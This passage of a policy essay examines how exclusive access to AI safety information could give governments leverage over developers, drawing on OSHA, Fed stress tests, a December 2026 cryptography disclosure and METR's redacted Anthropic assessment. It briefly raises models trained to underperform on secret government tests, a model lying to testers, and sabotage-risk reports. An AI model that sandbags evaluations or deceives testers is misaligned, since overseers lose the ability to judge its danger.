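A study of American workplaces suggests that companies can strongly fear what outsiders would do if they knew more. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

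OSHA can't rely on inspections alone. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces that had to follow the rules, according to Johnson's 2017 draft of the study. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters set a common policy that regional offices would issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations in detail and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

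The cutoff allowed Johnson to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was far more likely to appear in a press release. Johnson found that other workplaces in the same sector, within 5 kilometres of the penalised one, went on to have fewer violations if the penalty was just above the cutoff than if it was just below.

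In the 2017 draft, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at each neighbouring workplace, a fall of 73 percent. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Publicity about one employer therefore seemed to improve its neighbours' compliance more than inspecting them would have. The neighbours also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection. Johnson's 2022 slides report effects up to 50 kilometres away.

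The figure of 210 inspections is less certain than the general finding because it depends a good deal on the method. The 2017 draft conservatively estimated at least 40, which is still a lot of inspections for a press release to replace.

In areas with strong unions, employers improved substantially after a press release about a neighbour, whether or not their own workers belonged to a union, but in areas with weak unions they did not improve at all. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Local newspaper coverage made the effect larger. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, suggests that the decline of unions and local news could make press releases less effective in future.

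#### Who decides what to publicise

If a press release has this much force, the official who decides whether to issue one has power over employers. Before 2009, OSHA's ten regional offices largely set their own criteria for issuing releases. New England and the Southeast used a $40,000 cutoff, the Midwest used $100,000, and some regions issued almost none. The same violation could therefore make the news in one state but not in another.

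National politics has affected the practice since then. OSHA issued no press releases for about a month after Donald Trump first took office in January 2017. ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* reports that the first one after that promoted a safety partnership with a construction trade group. In September 2020 the Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, told its agencies not to publicise penalties before "achieving a successful outcome", except in extraordinary circumstances, according to Safety+Health's *DOL guidance memo instructs OSHA to halt news releases about employer penalties*. But in February 2026, during Trump's second term, OSHA was again announcing citations against named employers, according to its *News Releases* (2026).

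According to JD Supra, employers complained that the department treated its first findings as final in the releases and did not publish updates when it later withdrew a citation. Their objection was reasonable. Even an accusation that turns out to be wrong can do lasting damage, so an official who can choose whether to publicize one can make a stronger threat.

Johnson did not examine whether officials ever traded silence for a concession, but the study shows that they had something worth trading. It also suggests a fixed cutoff as a partial remedy, since this leaves officials much less choice about whom to expose than case-by-case decisions do. Inspectors still have some discretion, because they calculate the penalty partly from their own judgement of how likely a violation is to cause a severe accident, and could in principle choose a figure just below the cutoff.

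#### Selective use of public information

The study also gives some reason to think that information can remain useful for selective pressure after everyone has it. Johnson's draft suggests that a press release might tell workers something they didn't know, convince managers that OSHA is cracking down on a particular hazard, or simply remind them that safety rules exist. The last two could happen even if every fact in the release were already public.

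A government could do something similar with AI reports. Suppose five developers each publish a long document admitting to a flaw in a model's behaviour, and a minister holds a press conference about only one of the documents. Anyone could have read all five, but the developer that the minister singled out now has a problem that the other four don't. The union result suggests that informing workers matters more than reminding managers, so publication in advance would probably take away much of the minister's power, but not all of it.

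Johnson's numbers do not carry over to AI. OSHA oversees a large number of fairly similar workplaces, and most of the effect came from nearby employers that wanted to avoid similar publicity. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they already follow one another closely. OSHA also wrote its own releases, which reported violations of established standards. Under a disclosure law, the developer writes the report and can choose the mildest accurate wording. AI companies' response would also depend on whether their employees, customers and investors have the power and desire to react. AI engineers may have strong bargaining power without a union, but Johnson's evidence concerns workers who were themselves in danger.

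### Secret tests at the Federal Reserve

American bank supervisors rely heavily on confidential information. Examiners rate each bank's condition, and the bank cannot legally publish its rating. Some of an examiner's influence plausibly comes from this secrecy, because a bank that fixes a problem in private avoids alarming its depositors. But examiners also have strong legal powers, and it is hard to tell how much of a bank's cooperation comes from the secrecy and how much from those powers.

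The Federal Reserve's annual stress test is more revealing, because the Fed recently decided to publish much of what it used to keep secret. The test estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps determine the bank's stress capital buffer, which is extra capital it must hold to absorb losses. Until recently, the Fed did not fully disclose the models it uses to estimate these losses, so banks could not reliably predict their own requirements.

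The banks knew their own finances, but the Fed kept secret how it would judge them. Publishing the Fed's models is therefore different from making a developer publish what it has told an agency. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a government test whose questions and pass mark the developer is not allowed to see.

#### How disclosure came about

Hintze (2026) writes that the biggest banks had long sought disclosure and that Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, supported it. In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would change the test. Groups representing large banks sued the Fed the same month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules.

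In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the 2026 stress test. Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the change in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* but was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the bank groups that had sued were pleased that anyone would be able to review the models.

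The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments on the scenarios every year, and on any major change to the models. It will base each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results. According to Bao's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the averaging begins in 2028 so that the Fed uses only results from models the public has commented on.

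AI developers have less reason to welcome disclosure than the banks did. The banks stood to gain from seeing a regulator's secrets, and they had the money and lawyers to demand it. An AI disclosure law would require developers to publish their own secrets, and they could use their money and lawyers to oppose it. But if a government test ever determined whether a company could sell its model, developers would probably want to see the test for the same reasons as the banks.

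#### What supporters and critics expect

Bowman expects publication to help banks understand their requirements, improve the models through public feedback, and increase confidence that the test is fair. Bao reports that the Fed estimates the final rules will reduce year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

The one vote against came from Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair. In an earlier dissent, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gave ten objections, several of which concern what a regulator loses when it reveals how it judges companies:

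- Banks are likely to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to make temporary changes to their finances so that they look safer on paper.
- Banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements and ignore the parts that understate risk, so repeated rounds of comment will tend to push requirements down.
- Banks will hold less capital above the legal minimum, since they will have less need of a cushion against an unexpected result.
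- Banks may neglect their own methods of finding risks and concentrate on the Fed's, which could leave them all exposed to the same mistake.

Barr's point about capital above the legal minimum bears most directly on leverage. He says banks hold more capital than the law requires and will reduce the excess when the test becomes more routine. If he is right, the Fed's secrecy has led banks to hold capital that the Fed never formally demanded, and they will hold less of it after publication. The Fed will keep its legal power to set capital requirements. The weak version of the argument predicts both results.

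Barr's largest number comes from the Fed's new models, not from their publication, which the Fed proposed at the same time. If the Fed had used the new models of credit, market and operational risk in the 2024 or 2025 tests, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of the difference, but Barr doubted that this would last because the revenue model relies on the banks' own estimates.

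Senator Elizabeth Warren also opposed the changes, saying that certainty for banks is "the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide", Banking Dive reported. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow and thinks the Fed should stop using it to set requirements. It should instead be a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions, according to Bao. This approach would rely more on supervisors' judgement, so it would probably give them more discretion over individual banks.

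#### What the evidence is worth so far

So far these are mostly predictions. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that take public comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze requirements at outdated levels, and saw it as an example of the stagnation that the comment process would cause. Bao reports that all the large banks passed the 2026 test and then paid out record amounts to shareholders. This does not prove that disclosure has weakened the Fed, since the buffers had not changed and banks raise payouts for many reasons.

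The comparison with stress tests fits government testing of AI better than it fits developers' reports. A developer that knew the exact questions in a government test of hacking or weapons knowledge could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score counted as safe. The testers, and everyone who relied on them, would then know less about the model. Testers may therefore have good reason to keep the questions secret, and a law requiring companies to disclose information would not remove the advantage this gives them over the developer. Publishing the standard a model has to meet is less risky, and would make it harder for officials to change the standard for a company they dislike.

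Barr also warned that the Fed could not take the models back if publishing them turned out to be a mistake, and argued that it should have asked whether disclosure was a good idea before disclosing anything. A bank regulator can spend time and effort writing new models, but a developer that has published a dangerous method may have no comparable way to repair the damage.

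## Information too dangerous to publish

Some of what frontier developers know would help criminals or hostile states if published. A sensible disclosure law would let developers withhold this information, but governments would probably still want to see it, so officials would keep exclusive access. How much this matters depends on how much information is that dangerous, and on whether officials could use it to put pressure on a developer.

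The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the kinds in Bostrom's catalogue matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon.
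- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. Bostrom includes cases where merely showing that something is possible encourages others to try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An adversary has many possible ways to do harm, and learning which of them experts fear most saves a long search.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious such harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. The categories help describe the risk of a disclosure, but they aren't enough to decide whether a developer should make it. Secrecy also has risks, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable and work harder on it.

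### Three things a developer might publish

Suppose a developer finds that its new model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, which is the threshold in its safety framework. It could publish only the fact that the model has passed this threshold, without any instructions for making a weapon. This might still create an idea or attention hazard by alerting malicious people that the model is worth using or stealing. The extra risk seems small, because the general danger is already well known and even appears in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

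The test questions and answers are more dangerous. Experts choose questions that cover the difficult steps, so a full set of correct answers could work as a study guide, which is a data hazard. The questions alone would still show which steps are difficult. Scores by topic are somewhere in between, since a reader could learn from them what kind of help the model is best at giving.

A working method of attack is the clearest data hazard. How long it stays dangerous depends on how long it takes to put a defence in place. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the method then does little harm to anyone who has installed the update. Replacing a weak encryption algorithm across the internet takes years. There may be no adequate defence against a biological method.

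News that a model had passed the threshold would put more pressure on a developer than the hazardous details would, because customers, investors and legislators would react mainly to that news. Few of them would care about the test answers, and an official who threatened to leak a weapon recipe would be threatening the public far more than the company. A publication law with a narrow exemption for hazardous details could therefore still remove most of a government's informational leverage.

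Jailbreaks are an important exception because they are both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the developer. The developer can't safely reveal the details of a jailbreak until it has a fix, but it could still admit that one exists.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and lets computers check who sent a message. Some cryptographic weaknesses are safe to publish. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic posted in July 2026, describes improved attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

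Anthropic was much more secretive about a later set of findings. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each company had been testing unreleased models "in recent months" when its researchers discovered, independently of the other company's, that certain cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic are weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

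The companies reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government first, then consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". Their statement leaves out the names of the algorithms, the companies' methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

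By then the public had known for three days that something was wrong. On December 2 the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's guidance also told these operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites.

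Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. When asked why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA.

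#### Why immediate publication was unrealistic

No existing state law would have forced the companies to publish. The models were unreleased, so no transparency report was due, and finding a weakness during a test is probably not a critical safety incident. If a broader law had required immediate publication, the companies and both governments would almost certainly have resisted it.

The best argument against publishing would have been that encryption takes a long time to change. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their move to post-quantum standards forward by several years, and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. If the companies had published a method in the autumn of 2026, attackers could have had months or years to use it against systems that hadn't yet changed. Even if the companies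 had named only the algorithms, other laboratories with strong models would have known where to look.

That argument applies to the method and perhaps the names of the algorithms. It is much weaker for the fact that a discovery had been made, which the government eventually published without obviously helping attackers.

Partial secrecy also let out clues that any foreign intelligence agency could have read. The security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects those that circulated within days. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, compared the algorithms in the NSA's guidance and inferred which common type might be affected. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, revealed that the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both main kinds of older web encryption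 were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier passed on a source's report about one specific algorithm.

### What the US government gained, and for how long

The length of the government's head start is uncertain because the companies have not published the dates of their discoveries, but the dates when they paused related research give some indication. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October, according to one source, and Google's in November.

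If the NSA asked Anthropic to pause because of what the company had reported, officials knew about the findings at least one to two months before the public knew they existed. Officials still had a head start on the algorithms and methods in early December, and it could last until most important systems have changed their encryption.

Besides the US government, Britain knew by December 3, and Cloudflare had been told at least something. Soghoian understands that others who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. These people do little to reduce the government's informational advantage because they can't freely share what they know.

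Yet this secret probably gave officials little leverage over the companies. The weaknesses are in widely used mathematics, and finding and reporting them reflects fairly well on both firms. Leaking the method would have endangered the government's own networks. In the earlier formula, both the harm to the developer (h) and the chance that the government would carry out a threat (q) were low.

The NSA did not need secret knowledge to request the research pauses. If everyone had known about the weaknesses, the companies would still have had much the same reasons to agree, including concern for national security and a wish to stay on good terms with the state. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly accepted the government's role and called encryption "a little bit of special case".

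Secrecy did help the government in two other ways. While the pauses were secret, independent cryptographers could not argue against them. Reuters' sources said researchers were frustrated that leading American companies were at a standstill just as attention was turning to weaknesses in old algorithms. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it may be able to exploit a weakness until its targets change their encryption. Soghoian points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses.

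The second benefit gives the agency a reason to want such findings before anyone else. Reuters' sources say it is considering a rule that would guarantee it a first look at any significant AI code-breaking result, along with a requirement for security clearances. Reuters could not establish whether this would be a formal legal requirement. If it were, the agency would routinely get early access in this field.

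How long any such advantage lasts depends on other countries' laboratories. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. In the same story, Soghoian argued that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If so, secrecy will protect people less as hostile states make the same discoveries, and defenders who still lack the details will be at a disadvantage.

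### The chemical-plant restrictions of 1999

The United States faced a similar conflict over chemical accidents. The Clean Air Act requires plants that handle large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans, which include an analysis of how a hypothetical accident, including the worst case, could affect the surrounding area. The original law made the entire plan public, according to the Federal Register (2001). People living near a plant could have used it to learn how much danger they were in.

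The worry was that terrorists could use the same analyses to choose a target, especially if someone put them all online. Congress responded with a new law in August 1999. EPA and FBI's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), a fact sheet named after the law, explains that the law barred officials from disclosing these sections of the plans to the public.

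The ban was meant to give the government time to write more detailed rules. As the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2000) explained, the law exempted the analyses from freedom of information requests for one year, and for longer if the government adopted rules restricting access within that year. The EPA and Department of Justice published the final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), on August 4, 2000, one day before the law's first anniversary. The access rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), in August 2026, 26 years later.

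Officials kept the full data. About 15,000 plants had filed plans by April 2000, according to the EPA and Department of Justice. Under the new rules, the public could read the analyses in reading rooms after showing identification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA Issues Worst Case Scenario Regulations* criticised the rules as too lax, because the reading rooms did not have to record visitors and nothing stopped a visitor from posting the information online. The rules made the data hard to collect in bulk but did not make any one plant's analysis completely secret.

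That compromise probably left officials with little leverage over individual plants, because a neighbour who was worried enough could go and read the analysis, and an official who threatened to publish it would have been threatening to break the law. EPA (2013) guidance warns of criminal penalties for sharing the data except under the permitted conditions.

An AI law could copy those penalties. If officials risked prosecution for selectively releasing a confidential report, developers would have less reason to fear such a release, even though the report stayed secret. The penalties would not help where the law lets officials choose whether to pass on information, as California's does with incident reports.

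The chemical case also shows that the public can lose useful information when a worst-case analysis is withheld. Such an analysis helps a family decide where to live for much the same reasons that it helps a terrorist. This conflict is less common for much AI safety information, because the public can usually learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to misuse it.

### Publishing part of the information

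Three proposals are meant to inform the public without spreading the dangerous details. A developer could publish only whether a model has crossed a threshold, or publish everything after a delay. Alternatively, a public body could read the full report and issue a summary.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much exclusivity each would remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, an official knows a model has crossed a threshold. The developer would lose 80 if the fact came out and another 20 if the details did. If the developer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the official would release both after it refused a demand, the information adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 to its expected loss from refusing.

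| What the public receives | What only officials know | Information term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The fact and the details | 30 |
| The fact, at once | The details | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Everything, on a fixed later date | The fact and the details until that date, then nothing | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 before the date, if early release costs the developer 25; then 0 |
| A public body's summary, covering the fact and half of the damaging details | The other details | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

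**Threshold publication** removes most of the leverage in this example because outsiders care most about the fact itself. It can also happen immediately, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed for major new capabilities. It works less well if the details are the embarrassing part, for instance because they show the developer ignored earlier warnings.

The government's December 2 announcement was roughly a threshold notice, and the reaction was discouraging. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages that left even experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply, cybersecurity stocks rose, and an American official told people not to hoard food. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into a rushed upgrade that could cost more and take important systems offline.

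Some of this was avoidable. Three days later, the companies said in a statement that the newer standards were unaffected and that switching to them would solve the problem. A threshold notice could include that kind of practical information from the start. Such notices would also cause less alarm if they were routine and used definitions that everyone had seen in advance.

**Delayed publication** gives officials exclusive access during the delay, but a firm publication date weakens their leverage because they can only threaten to reveal early what everyone will learn anyway. The strength of that threat depends on what happens before the date. A developer that plans to sell shares before then may fear early release nearly as much as the release of information that would otherwise stay secret.

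The delay must also end. If officials can extend it at their discretion, a developer that wants more time has a new reason to please them. Delay works for a cryptographic weakness because publishing it becomes much safer once important systems have changed their algorithms, but there may never be a safe date to publish a way to make a weapon. The chemical-plant law shows the danger of letting the government renew its own exemption.

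A summary by a public body could tell people more than a threshold notice, because its writers would have read the full report and could judge what was safe to release. But if they work for the agency that wants something from the developer, they can offer the developer milder wording or a better release date in exchange. An independent body would have less opportunity to make such a trade.

People may not learn much from a summary either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement on December 3. Soghoian complains that the statement named no algorithms and seemed to concern not the secret findings but separate research that Anthropic had already published. Britain's NCSC revealed few technical details but was more helpful, because it confirmed that the discovery was real and different from the published work. However,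 it had received its information from the United States.

The three approaches can work together. A developer could announce at once that a threshold had been crossed and publish the details on a fixed date, while a public body explained any passages that had to stay secret for longer. This would leave governments with a little exclusive information in most cases, and more in the few cases where the details remain dangerous indefinitely.

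### Who can check a claim of danger

All of these proposals require somebody to decide what is too dangerous to publish. Outsiders have trouble checking that decision without the withheld information. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the July findings, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a full attack is easy to verify because the researchers can share their code and anyone can check that it recovers secret keys. A subtler result, such as one that makes an attack somewhat faster, is harder to verify. A computer-verified proof helps, but human experts may still have to check that it proves the right statement.

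Both kinds of check usually involve publishing the method. For some full attacks, independent experts could instead create a test key and ask the company to recover it, which would show that the attack worked without showing how. This would still reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would not work for an attack that still takes too much computing power to carry out. There is no comparably safe demonstration for a biological weapon.

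Both developers and governments can exaggerate how dangerous information is. A developer can describe commercially valuable or embarrassing information as dangerous, and may be sincere, since the same fact can be all three. These motives can be hard to separate. For example, Anthropic justified its redactions in METR's assessment of its research partly by the risk of speeding up other developers. A government can also claim that information is dangerous to hide its own mistakes, protect an intelligence advantage or stop research it dislikes. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the United States classified it.

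Developers and governments can also agree to keep something secret for different reasons, and then nobody who knows the facts has much interest in challenging the decision. The cryptography case was partly like this, although in their statement the companies stressed the need to move quickly and quoted no official claim that research should stop. They also cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

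## Trade secrets, redactions and constitutional limits on forced publication

Developers also withhold information that would help competitors a great deal but terrorists very little. American disclosure laws let them redact trade secrets, and a law that prohibited such redactions would face constitutional challenges. The withheld passages can give a government leverage only if officials have access to them, and at present they often don't.

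### What counts as a trade secret

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it has independent economic value, "actual or potential", because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. *CA Educ Code Section 89916.5* repeats this definition for the records of certain university organisations. Federal law and other states use similar tests.

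Model weights and new algorithms easily qualify. So could a great deal else inside an AI company, as Hattingh explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025):

- a procedure for testing a model, if a rival who knew the basic idea could copy it;
- a failed approach, since knowing what doesn't work saves a rival the cost of trying it;
- a model's architecture, its training data or the computing power behind it;
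- the mere fact that a developer is pursuing a capability or has achieved it.

The last of these is the hardest for a disclosure law to handle. When information is dangerous, a developer can usually announce that a model has crossed a threshold and withhold the hazardous details. That doesn't work if the announcement itself reveals what rivals most want to know, such as that an expensive line of research has succeeded.

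A capability is hard to call secret once the model is on sale, because any customer can test for it. A finding that a model lied to its testers could badly hurt its developer, but it isn't clearly a trade secret, because a rival would struggle to build anything with it. Much of what an official could use to embarrass a company is therefore on the edge of trade-secret law or outside it. But a company can nearly always argue that the law applies. It might say that the finding reveals how its private test works, and Hattingh points out that such claims often go unresolved until somebody argues them in court. Companies have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the software that American courts use in sentencing.

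### Who decides what to redact

California's SB 53 lets developers make the first decision about what to redact from the documents they publish. They may redact information to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). They must describe what kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

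The act gives outsiders no automatic right to see that text and sets up no procedure for contesting a redaction. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but it would have to show that a redaction was unnecessary, and at first it would not have read the redacted passage. ZwillGen nonetheless advises companies not to redact so much that their disclosures stop being useful.

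Hattingh criticised four state bills, from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, as they stood in September 2025. All four protected trade secrets however much the public needed the information, and none let anyone formally challenge a company's trade secret claim. California enacted its bill with both features. The New York, Michigan and Illinois bills would have let the attorney general request the unredacted safety protocol, and New York's would have let its homeland security division do the same. Governor Hochul's amendments then brought New York's act closer to California's, which contains no such right.

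Illinois kept the yearly outside audit from its 2025 draft, but officials may still see only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by developers, with much else to check, would have the interest or expertise to judge a disputed trade-secret claim.

The states seem to have settled for less official access than the drafts offered. This weakens enforcement, but it also means that in most cases a trade-secret redaction hides information from the state as well as the public, so officials can't bargain with it.

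### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best-documented redactions so far come from a voluntary project that no disclosure law governed. From August to October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

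METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's data. It committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

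Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 percent, with substantial uncertainty.

METR could state these conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Bot Mutiny describes a table in which METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

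#### What a reader can and cannot conclude

A reader can learn a fair amount from the public version. An outside group that Anthropic did not pay examined the company's internal data and reached a clear, if uncertain, view, with which Anthropic broadly agrees. The public benchmark analysis also supports that view, showing that scores on Anthropic's version of a composite index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

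But that analysis alone can't support the conclusion. Bot Mutiny notes that under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic removed, both for its final estimate of about two and for its view that AI caused most of the change. They also can't tell how soon a bottleneck might slow progress, which is probably the most important question for policymakers.

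Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. The redacted passages could contain a stronger argument or just more reasons for doubt.

There are two further reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and improving capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

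#### The two versions of the August report

An earlier document, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, shows the difference a redaction can make. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. The private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

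The public sentence sounded more confident than the private one, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

If an official had been the only outsider to read the private version that August, they could have had some leverage over the company, because legislators deciding whether to regulate it would have cared how that version differed from the public one. A rival would also have benefited from the exact figures, which it could have used to estimate the return on investing in AI research assistants. The same passage can therefore be both a trade secret and a source of leverage.

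#### A government that asked and got nothing

No law gave the British Parliament METR's full findings. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for them, and the company refused on December 4. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, explained in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

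Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, recognising the case for keeping the material out of print but saying this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". The committee asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's point is reasonable, since a committee that keeps a secret doesn't speed up anybody's research. If Anthropic agreed, though, the committee would know something that most outsiders don't. Publication is supposed to remove that sort of informational advantage, and the committee would have it because publication was unacceptable to the company.

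### Leaving things out without redacting them

Nobody seems to have counted the redactions in documents that developers have published under SB 53. A count might be misleading anyway, because a developer writes its own framework and reports and can often protect a secret by leaving it out.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's voluntary February 2026 report on risks from automated research. It found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. However, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. Readers got summaries of the results. For another voluntary report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR (2026) summarized the redactions in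 its public review.

Outside evaluators can also leave things out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, METR acknowledges that it removed some interesting supporting detail and flagged only the removals it judged relevant enough to its conclusions about risk. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the exercise.

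A rule on redactions would therefore miss much of what developers withhold. To make them disclose it, a law would have to specify what a report must contain, such as scores on named tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes such requirements for models used inside a company, including the share of internal computing that goes to them and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

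The same paper acknowledges the commercial objections. A figure for computing power can reveal that a new model is coming, and learning that one company has moved much of its computing to internal research may push its rivals to do the same. The paper suggests publishing normalised figures or high-level summaries instead, and giving regulators information about how models are related shortly before releasing it to the public. These compromises are sensible, but each would leave regulators with more detailed or earlier information than the public.

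### When publication takes property

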